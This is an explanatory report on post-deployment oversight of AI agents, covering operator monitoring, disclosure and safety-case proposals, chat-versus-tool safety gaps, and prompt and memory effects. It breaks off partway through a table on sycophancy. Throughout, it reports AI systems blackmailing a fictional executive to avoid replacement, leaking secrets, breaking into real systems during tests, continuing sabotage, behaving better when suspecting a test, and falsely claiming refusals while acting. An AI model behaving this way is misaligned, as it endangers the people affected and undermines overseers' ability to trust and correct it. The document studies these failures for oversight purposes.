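OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model because its own staff were using it. Operators (the developers and deployers that run AI systems) and advocates of outside assessment agree that crowd probing cannot find such faults, but they disagree about who should look for them. Operators say they should do it themselves because they hold the records and can switch a system off. The advocates reply that an operator also decides what to look for, what counts as an incident and what to publish.

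### What operators can see and do

Someone who posts a strange chatbot reply has one sample, while a developer that runs an agent on its own systems can keep every command the agent gave and ask the employee who set the task what they wanted. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that long tasks need this fuller view. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, and many safety controls check only one action at a time.

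After the model got around limits on what it could reach, OpenAI paused access to it. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged the missed cases to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

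An outsider could not have done this, because only OpenAI had the original tasks and the power to stop the model. But OpenAI gave no figures for the replay. It also noted that a replayed model does not always try the same thing again, so a run without misbehavior may be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise calls monitoring after deployment essential. It argues that tests before release cannot fully capture how independently an agent works, because this depends on the user and the product as well as the model. For example, Anthropic's study of real use found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

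Real use also helps because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that monitored internal use was its main protection against this, but conceded that staff give a model less varied and less hostile tasks than testers do.

In one exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem. Its monitoring could detect the behavior, but nothing staff were then doing with Anthropic's models would have triggered it. Internal use therefore reveals only the faults that appear in the kinds of work staff do.

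*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control.

Operators can also act on what they find, while the public can only press them to act. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

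The operators' last argument is that they have to keep some of the record private because it contains customers' data and trade secrets. Anthropic removed text from the public version of its Mythos Preview report that it thought would help people misuse AI, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It gave its technical staff the full text, and promised to show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. In doing so, Anthropic conceded part of the case for outside assessors, since readers of the public version cannot judge what is missing.

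### What operators get to choose

An operator can have every transcript and still miss incidents recorded in them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. In August, while assembling files for METR, its staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

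Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It used a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they were preparing to show their files to someone else. Charnock and colleagues' paper on disclosure cites research showing that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, and something similar may have happened here. The wider search also supports relying on the operators, since an outsider would struggle to search 481 million transcripts without the company's help.

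Anthropic later changed its explanation too. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, the public would still have the first explanation. OpenAI's description of its remaining failures as low-severity is also one company's judgment, although OpenAI published some examples.

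There is some direct evidence that outsiders with access find problems insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found weaknesses in unreleased versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened.

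Assessors can also find problems in a model's conduct. An external partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an AI research task that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic noted that the setup was artificial but still considered the result material to its risk assessment. In all these cases, the developer had agreed to give outsiders access.

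### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to narrow the operator's choices by specifying what a developer should report about its internal models. They sort their questions into four categories and consider why a developer might object to each.

| Category | Example of a question | What outsiders would gain | What a developer may fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in fields such as cyberattack? | Early warning of a sudden jump in ability | Rivals learn its research plans and speed up their own work |
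| Usage | What tasks do the models do, and for how long without human steering? | A sense of how much damage an accident could do | It reveals how the company builds models, and may draw criticism |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring exists, and has the company tried to defeat it? | A chance for independent experts to spot weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
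| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid, and who has access? | Evidence on whether the company manages the risk responsibly | Embarrassment, which may discourage it from examining itself closely |

They propose to address most of these fears by splitting the report. The public would get a summary every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, while regulators and trusted assessors would get the sensitive details in confidence. They admit that confidentiality only partly solves the problem of embarrassment, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

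For developers unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues suggest four priorities:

1. Which concerning behaviors the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them.
2. How the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones.
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models.
4. What share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

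These should be fairly easy to disclose, but none of them covers how often a model has misbehaved. The paper says elsewhere, though, that disclosing recent incidents would help outsiders judge how frequent and severe such incidents are.

Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, so a developer could understate the risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a published claim creates a written record that regulators can use if it later proves false. But that only deters a company that expects someone to discover the truth, and discovery is less likely for internal use than for a public product. They therefore also want stronger outside oversight, and cite METR's 2026 assessment, for which four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models.

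### Making the operator argue its case

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want each developer to produce a safety case for its internal use of a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this use is acceptably safe. It covers three conditions for deliberate harm, which they apply both to models and to employees who might misuse them.

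A model that edits training code has the means to do harm if it is skilled enough to sabotage the code and hide what it did. It has a motive if it is inclined to sabotage the code, which researchers can test by giving it tasks in which it appears unwatched. It has the opportunity if its permissions allow the change and neither a person nor a monitor would catch it.

All three conditions have to hold for the harm to occur, so a developer could argue that any one is absent. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three in case one argument fails. They expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity have to be backed by regular attempts to defeat the safeguards. Arguments about motive should eventually matter most, but they are hard to support because a model can pretend to share its developer's aims.

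A developer would have to update its safety case within 14 days if a more capable model, weaker safeguards or a serious unforeseen incident undermined the old one. Otherwise it would report every three months. A new tool or an edited system prompt would not trigger a report by itself, although small changes in configuration can have large effects. OpenAI, for example, reduced ChatGPT's flattery by editing its system prompt. Delaney and colleagues rely on the quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up.

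Several of their rules respond directly to worries about the operator's discretion:

- The report must give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.
- The company must explain any evidence it leaves out, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. METR did this for GPT-5, when it explained that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.
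- The company should log unauthorized actions and other odd behavior even when they caused no serious harm. This leaves it less room to decide that something was not an incident.
- If one AI model monitors another, the company should state what fraction of known bad behavior the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

The safety standard requires a developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose, not that it is free of risk. If public systems became more dangerous, a riskier internal model could therefore pass.

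Delaney and colleagues say that reporting alone is not enough, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. They would also keep details of defenses against rogue employees out of public reports, much as companies rarely publish the results of attempts to break into their own systems.

### Who sees a company's agent at work

When a model works inside the laboratory that built it, one company can hold the whole record, but in other businesses several parties each hold part of it. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent from the previous section does split a $12,000 purchase of parts into three $4,000 orders so that no manager has to approve them.

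| Party | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Requests that reach the model, and the replies | Whether the orders went through, and whether a manager reviewed them |
| Manufacturer | Its own logs, orders and approvals | Whether agents at other companies do the same |
| Employee who wanted the parts | The parts arriving | How the agent bought them |
| Supplier | Three ordinary orders | That they came from one request to an agent |

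The developer may have even fewer records to review if the manufacturer has a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep the manufacturer's inputs and outputs. This protects the manufacturer's data, but the developer then cannot search old transcripts when it learns of a new kind of failure. The manufacturer would have to search its own logs, if it kept any.

Developers have a limited view even when they can study the data. Anthropic's study of agents included 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had requested through its public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. If the purchasing agent placed its three orders in unconnected requests, Anthropic might see three separate purchases, each within the limit. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial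 trades Claude ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Privacy rules prevented the study's researchers from reading the data, so they relied on Claude to classify it. In validation, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. The study also excluded groups of actions that only a few customers performed, which protects those customers but could hide an unusual and risky use. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs that product.

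These limits complicate a proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI. The paper proposed looking to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents because they tend to see all of an agent's inputs. That is more true of agents those companies run themselves than of agents that customers build on top of a model. The paper also discussed identifiers for agents and logs of their activity. A shared identifier might let the manufacturer and the developer match their records, but only if they were willing to share them.

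An assessor who has access only through the developer will miss whatever the developer cannot see. To find out whether the manufacturer's agent splits its orders, the assessor also needs the manufacturer's permission.

### What would make each group credible

Operators have the best records, so they need to show that they would notice a problem in those records. They could let an outsider plant examples of misbehavior in the logs, and they could then publish how many their monitors caught. They should also publish how many tasks they did and did not monitor.

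A company is more believable when it reports results that count against it. Anthropic tested new monitors on its three original incidents. The monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the episode as a simulation. Anthropic published this failure and the fourth incident, which outsiders might otherwise never have learned about.

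Assessors need to show that they can find what staff miss, and they are unlikely to do that by reading transcripts at random. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. If each run counts as one of the 481 million transcripts, an assessor who read 100,000 at random would have about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing even one of the seven. Assessors therefore need to choose where to search and to question the people who know the systems.

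METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents allows for some of this. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. An assessor that depends on a company's consent also has to show that it will publish findings the company dislikes.

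Deployers would have to show that somebody reads their logs and that the logs connect an agent's actions with the results. The manufacturer could do this by having an employee who did not set up the agent compare its orders with the original requests every month. That comparison would make the three $4,000 orders easy to spot.

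## Whether behavior in chat predicts behavior with tools

Relying on public use means assuming that a model behaves much the same with tools as it does in chat. Researchers test this by giving a model the same harmful request, such as changing a student's grade without permission, in chat and with tools, then comparing what it says with what it does. If the model refuses in chat but changes the grade when it has tools, anyone who tested it only in chat will be wrong about how it behaves as an agent.

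Early comparisons found that models refused harmful requests much less often as agents than in chat. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked directly, complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The survey also reports that Chiang and colleagues tested a model that refused every malicious task in chat but failed to refuse 46.6% of them as a web agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but later researchers have kept the basic design of comparing the same model in both settings.

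### An example with 100 requests

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in chat, and it complies with 20 and refuses 80. The tester then gives the model tools and sends the same requests again. The model acts on all 20 requests it complied with in chat, and on 15 it had refused.

| In chat | Acts with tools | Does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuses | 15 | 65 | 80 |
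| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The chat tester counts 20 failures, but the true number is 35. More chat testers would not find the other 15, because the model refuses those requests in chat.

The model acts on 15 of the 80 requests it refused, a share of 18.75%. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) call this share "conditioned divergence". They measured it in five open-weight models, using 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each tool had a rule forbidding an action, such as skipping a required approval, and a program checked the models' tool calls against these rules. The models broke a rule on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

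Converted to numbers per 100 requests, the results look different from the example:

| Model | Failures in chat | Unsafe actions with tools | Unsafe actions on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 54 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 29 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57 | 35 | 12 |
| Command-R-7B | 33 | 11 | 7 |

The chat test badly underestimated how often Qwen3-14B fails with tools, but it found more failures than the tool test did for three of the models. A model may explain in chat how to do something harmful but fail to call the tool that would do it. Command-R-7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It looks fairly safe in the tool test mainly because it seldom uses tools.

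More than half of Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe actions with tools were on requests it had refused in chat, so the failures in the two tests were mostly different. Its totals on the two tests were close, which makes the chat test seem more accurate than it was.

The tool test also misses some harm because it checks only tool calls. Gupta and colleagues counted a run as safe if the agent gave dangerous advice in words but called no tool.

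### Why tools make a difference

Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their agent requests but did not mention tools in their chat requests, so some of the gap between chat and agent behavior may come from the wording rather than the setting. Pressure does not explain most of the gap, because adding manipulative language to the agent requests made two models worse but had little or no harmful effect on the other three.

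*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. It kept the original requests and changed the setting one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of four models refused at each step.

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-12B |
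|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 94.1 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 93.5 |
| System prompt for an agent, but no tools | 96.3 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 94.0 |
| Tools available, with instructions to answer in words | 55.1 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Tools available, with instructions to use them | 9.6 | 29.5 | 79.4 | 78.0 |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions told them to reply in words, and telling them to use the tools reduced refusals further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, although these two models had behaved almost identically in conversation.

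The comparison is imperfect because a language model judged the conversations, while a program searched the agents' output for harmful tool calls. This difference in method alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 84 points.

Both teams also examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a request. After adding tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from these numbers whether a request was harmful. But the request had to register as considerably more harmful than without tools before the model refused it. This suggests that the models still detect the harm but are less likely to refuse because of it.

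Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

Anyone with a developer account can find this gap by repeating the requests with a few invented tools, but people who only use the chatbot cannot.

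### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also tell the user it won't do something it has already done. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in 17,420 runs of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model tools and compared its final message with its tool calls in the same run, so the study does not compare behavior in chat with behavior with tools. Most of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but some were direct.

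All six models sometimes refused in words while making a forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 was the worst, with 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%) accompanied by a forbidden call when the system prompt encouraged tool use, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt. A more cautious prompt made this less common, but it still happened 219 times across the six models.

Some of these cases are less bad than they sound. An agent makes its tool calls before it writes its final message, so it might look up a patient's records, realize that it shouldn't share them, and refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a failure because the agent has already accessed the records. A hospital might well agree, but it would still prefer this agent to one that hands the records over.

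That explanation does not fit everything GPT-5.2 did. In some runs, it replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while passing the real details to a tool. An employee who read only the message would think the agent had been careful.

The study also shows that models are hard to rank by their conduct with tools. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Refusing to use tools is a good response to a harmful request, but it is little evidence of what Claude would do in a job that constantly requires them.

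The scoring sometimes flagged innocent behavior too. It found forbidden calls in 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and in 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

### Newer models

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested more recent models, up to GPT-6-Luna. They sent each model 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, then sent the same requests to five existing science agents built on that model. Each request got three tries, and one harmful answer counted as a failure. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose or fell when the model ran inside an agent instead of alone.

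| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the 50 requests on its own and 2% inside STELLA, but 72% inside DrugAgent. Someone who knew only how GPT-5.2 behaved in chat could not have predicted which agent would be dangerous. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

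GPT-6-Luna is the best evidence that safety in chat carries over to agents, because none of the five agents made it more likely to fail on plain requests. Lee and colleagues also tested it with an automated attacker that kept revising its requests in response to the model's answers. This attacker was more successful against GPT-6-Luna inside each of the five agents than against the model alone. A crowd that found the chat model safe would have been right about plain requests to these agents but would have underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker.

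The table does not establish steady progress from left to right. OpenAI may have improved how its models behave inside agents, but the experiment does not show why the results changed, and Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the agents cause the failures. They also used GPT-5.5 to judge what the agents wrote and did not measure what the agents did.

### Evidence that dispositions carry over

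The matched tests also contain some evidence that behavior in chat carries over to tool use. The five models that Gupta and colleagues tested took no unsafe action on 48% to 90% of the requests they had refused in chat, though this was partly because they rarely used tools.

Better evidence comes from changing how a model behaves in chat and then checking whether its behavior as an agent changes too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model as an agent in invented situations where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs.

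Kutasov and colleagues made about 10,000 examples in which an AI model resisted a temptation much like those in the test, and trained the model on them. This only reduced misbehavior to 15%. Examples that included better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a much larger set of them to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on ordinary chats. In each one, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer. The model had no tools in these chats, and the dilemma was the user's. Yet this training reduced the model's own misbehavior as an agent almost to zero. It used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-copies of the test. The chat-trained model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

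The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, only slightly less often than before training.

This is good evidence that chat and agent behavior share a common source, which the case for public use depends on. It is weaker evidence that an outsider can predict how a model will act by watching it chat, because the experiment changed the model and then measured the result. A different model might give equally good advice but not follow it when using tools.

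Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing prediction. They trained a series of experimental models on documents about the constitution, and the models that did better on questions about its contents and their own values also tended to blackmail less. Outsiders can ask a chatbot similar questions, but the answers might not distinguish between models from different companies. The researchers had given their models different amounts of the same training, which could have improved both scores together. The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

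In the same research, Kutasov and colleagues explained why good behavior in chat had earlier failed to carry over to work with tools. Nearly all of Claude 4's training to avoid harm consisted of chats without tools, which they concluded had been enough for chat but not for agents. When they added descriptions of tools to such chats, the model's behavior as an agent improved faster during training, even though the tools were never useful for the task. This fits Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that merely showing a model tools can change what it refuses.

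The gap between behavior in chat and behavior with tools may partly result from how developers have trained their models, in which case it could shrink. The relationship between the two can change with each release, so outsiders may not be able to apply last year's measurement to this year's model.

### Sixteen models in a simulated company

The matched tests involve a request for something harmful, but Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would cause harm without being asked. It put 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval.

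In the main version, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace the model later that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic deliberately removed better options, for example by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was unreachable.

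Anthropic ran each model 100 times, then removed parts of the story to see which ones mattered. In a separate version, a supposed rival that shared the model's goals asked it for confidential blueprints, and the model faced no threat of replacement.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
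| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked information, in one of 100 runs. Finding out about the affair was therefore not enough to make the models blackmail Kyle. Directly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate to 37%.

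Anthropic did not run a chat version of the study, so the results can't show how behavior differs between chat and tool use. Ordinary chatting would be unlikely to reveal the behavior the study found, because that behavior depends on the model having a job, a set of emails and a way to act on them. But outsiders can repeat the experiment, because the main tests presented the emails as text and Anthropic published its code.

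Later Claude models do much better than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter post with the same title as Kutasov and colleagues' report, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the test without blackmailing anyone. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and the result doesn't cover other developers' models.

Passing this blackmail test is also weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios with similar temptations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed afterwards, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, but their training data may have included the published test. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the training data for the older models in their experiments could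 not have included it. They also say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests do not cover.

### Are the tests too artificial?

The simulated company is contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. The models had to choose between failure and harm, whereas real jobs usually offer other options. Putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may also have suggested to the models that they were supposed to connect them. Anthropic had also repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. A rate of 96% under these conditions doesn't estimate how often an office agent would blackmail someone, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the study.

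Even so, most of the other models also blackmailed Kyle, though Anthropic had not tuned the scenarios to them. The study tested whether models would do such things at all, and a contrived situation is good enough for that.

Kutasov and colleagues have since given an explanation that supports both sides. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On this account, the results depend on how much a scenario resembles fiction. But real inboxes also contain affairs and deadlines, and an agent that mistakes them for a story can still send harmful emails to real people.

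The matched tests use fairly plain requests, but they are artificial in a different way because their tools are imitations, with no logins and no consequences. Cartagena and Teixeira treat their unprotected runs as an upper limit on what a model would attempt in a real deployment. When they blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell. They detected no drop in attempts, though their test might have missed one smaller than about 10 points. Real access controls may therefore prevent much of the damage without changing what the model tries to do.

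### When a model suspects a test

If models behave better when they think someone is testing them, tests will understate the problem. Anthropic looked into this by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. In 500 runs:

| What the model concluded | Runs | Share that blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| It was a real deployment | 107 | 55.1% |
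| It was an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| It did not say | 69 | Not reported |

One reading is that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being watched, so it would behave worse in real use than in tests. More realistic scenarios would then produce more blackmail, which would answer the complaint that the scenarios exaggerate the danger.

The numbers support this less strongly than they seem to. The model itself chose whether to call the situation real, so Anthropic was not comparing two similar groups of runs. A model already inclined to blackmail Kyle might have been more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The same caution applies to events in 2026, when Claude models kept stating that they were in a simulation while they broke into real companies' systems.

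A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort chat tests. A stranger who asks a chatbot for something outrageous may look like a tester, and the model may answer as it would in a test. Crowd probing has an advantage because much of it comes from people using the product for their own purposes, so there is no test to detect.

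## What custom instructions and long-term memory change

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may be talking to slightly different configurations of it, because the model reads more than the question. Its input can also include instructions from the company running the chatbot and notes the service has stored about each user.

### How instructions and memories reach the model

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes system prompts as layers. The developer writes the base instructions, a deployer can add its own, and the user's message comes last. A recipe company might tell the model to "provide healthy recipes", so a user who asks only what to cook gets a salad. When the layers conflict, the developer's instructions are supposed to take priority, followed by the deployer's. Each company usually sees only the layer it wrote. Asking the chatbot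 for its instructions is unreliable, partly because some system prompts include instructions to keep them confidential.

Memory often enters the same way. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini turn past conversations into short statements about the user, such as "the user is vegetarian". The software usually pastes these statements into the system prompt when a new conversation starts. The model's weights stay the same. (This account relies partly on outsiders who got chatbots to reveal their system prompts.)

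If S is the instructions, M the stored memories and q the question, the model draws its answer y from a distribution that depends on all three:

y ~ f(· | S, M, q)

Suppose two users each ask whether to put their savings into a brother's restaurant. The system's stored memory records that one believes family always comes first and that the other once lost money on a café. The system prompt and the question are the same, but the memories differ, so the model may encourage the first user and warn the second. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a good adviser would also consider their histories.

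Other systems keep a larger store and search it for whatever seems relevant to the question. Some agents keep their memory in files that they read and edit themselves.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when someone tags it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorization. Throughout the day, Grok brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to dozens of posts, including some about unrelated subjects (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*).

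The next day, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The person who made the change had bypassed the existing review process. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

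Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to that instruction, which xAI removed on July 8.

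xAI later gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its finding that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought back outdated instructions. These led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

According to The Decoder, xAI blamed the prompt rather than the model. But Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Both explanations could be true if the instructions brought out something the model had learned in training. The public saw Grok's behavior within a day but had to rely on xAI for an explanation of its cause.

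Anyone reading a thread could see Grok's replies, so people could tell that others were getting the same strange answers. If a company made a similar change to an assistant that only its staff use, each employee would see only their own conversations. They would probably still complain about political rants, but to the IT department rather than in public. A less noticeable change might produce no complaints. The Grok episodes don't show whether such changes happen in private, or how often.

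### One hidden line about the user

Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from 2024 that their user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. Either the system prompt identified the user's group or the user did so in their own message. The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

A program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest across all the supposed users. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 when written for socialists and 0.1 when written for liberals, and the other scores fell in between, the range would be 0.6. They averaged these ranges for each version, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

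| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the system prompt stated it than when the user did. GPT-4o mini showed essentially no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when a system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user said so directly.

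But the two versions also differed in wording. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction may explain much of the gap, so the experiment is weak evidence about placement. It still shows that an instruction users cannot see can change the model's answers.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should get an organ transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in a caricature of Black speech and ranked the patients A, C, B, D. When the user gave the same information, the model ranked them A, B, C, D. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number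 in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four patients make six pairs, and only B and C switched places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A user who received either ranking would have no reason to suspect that another was possible.

### Stored memories and flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether memory makes models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts by people who, according to other Reddit users, had behaved badly. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

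Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
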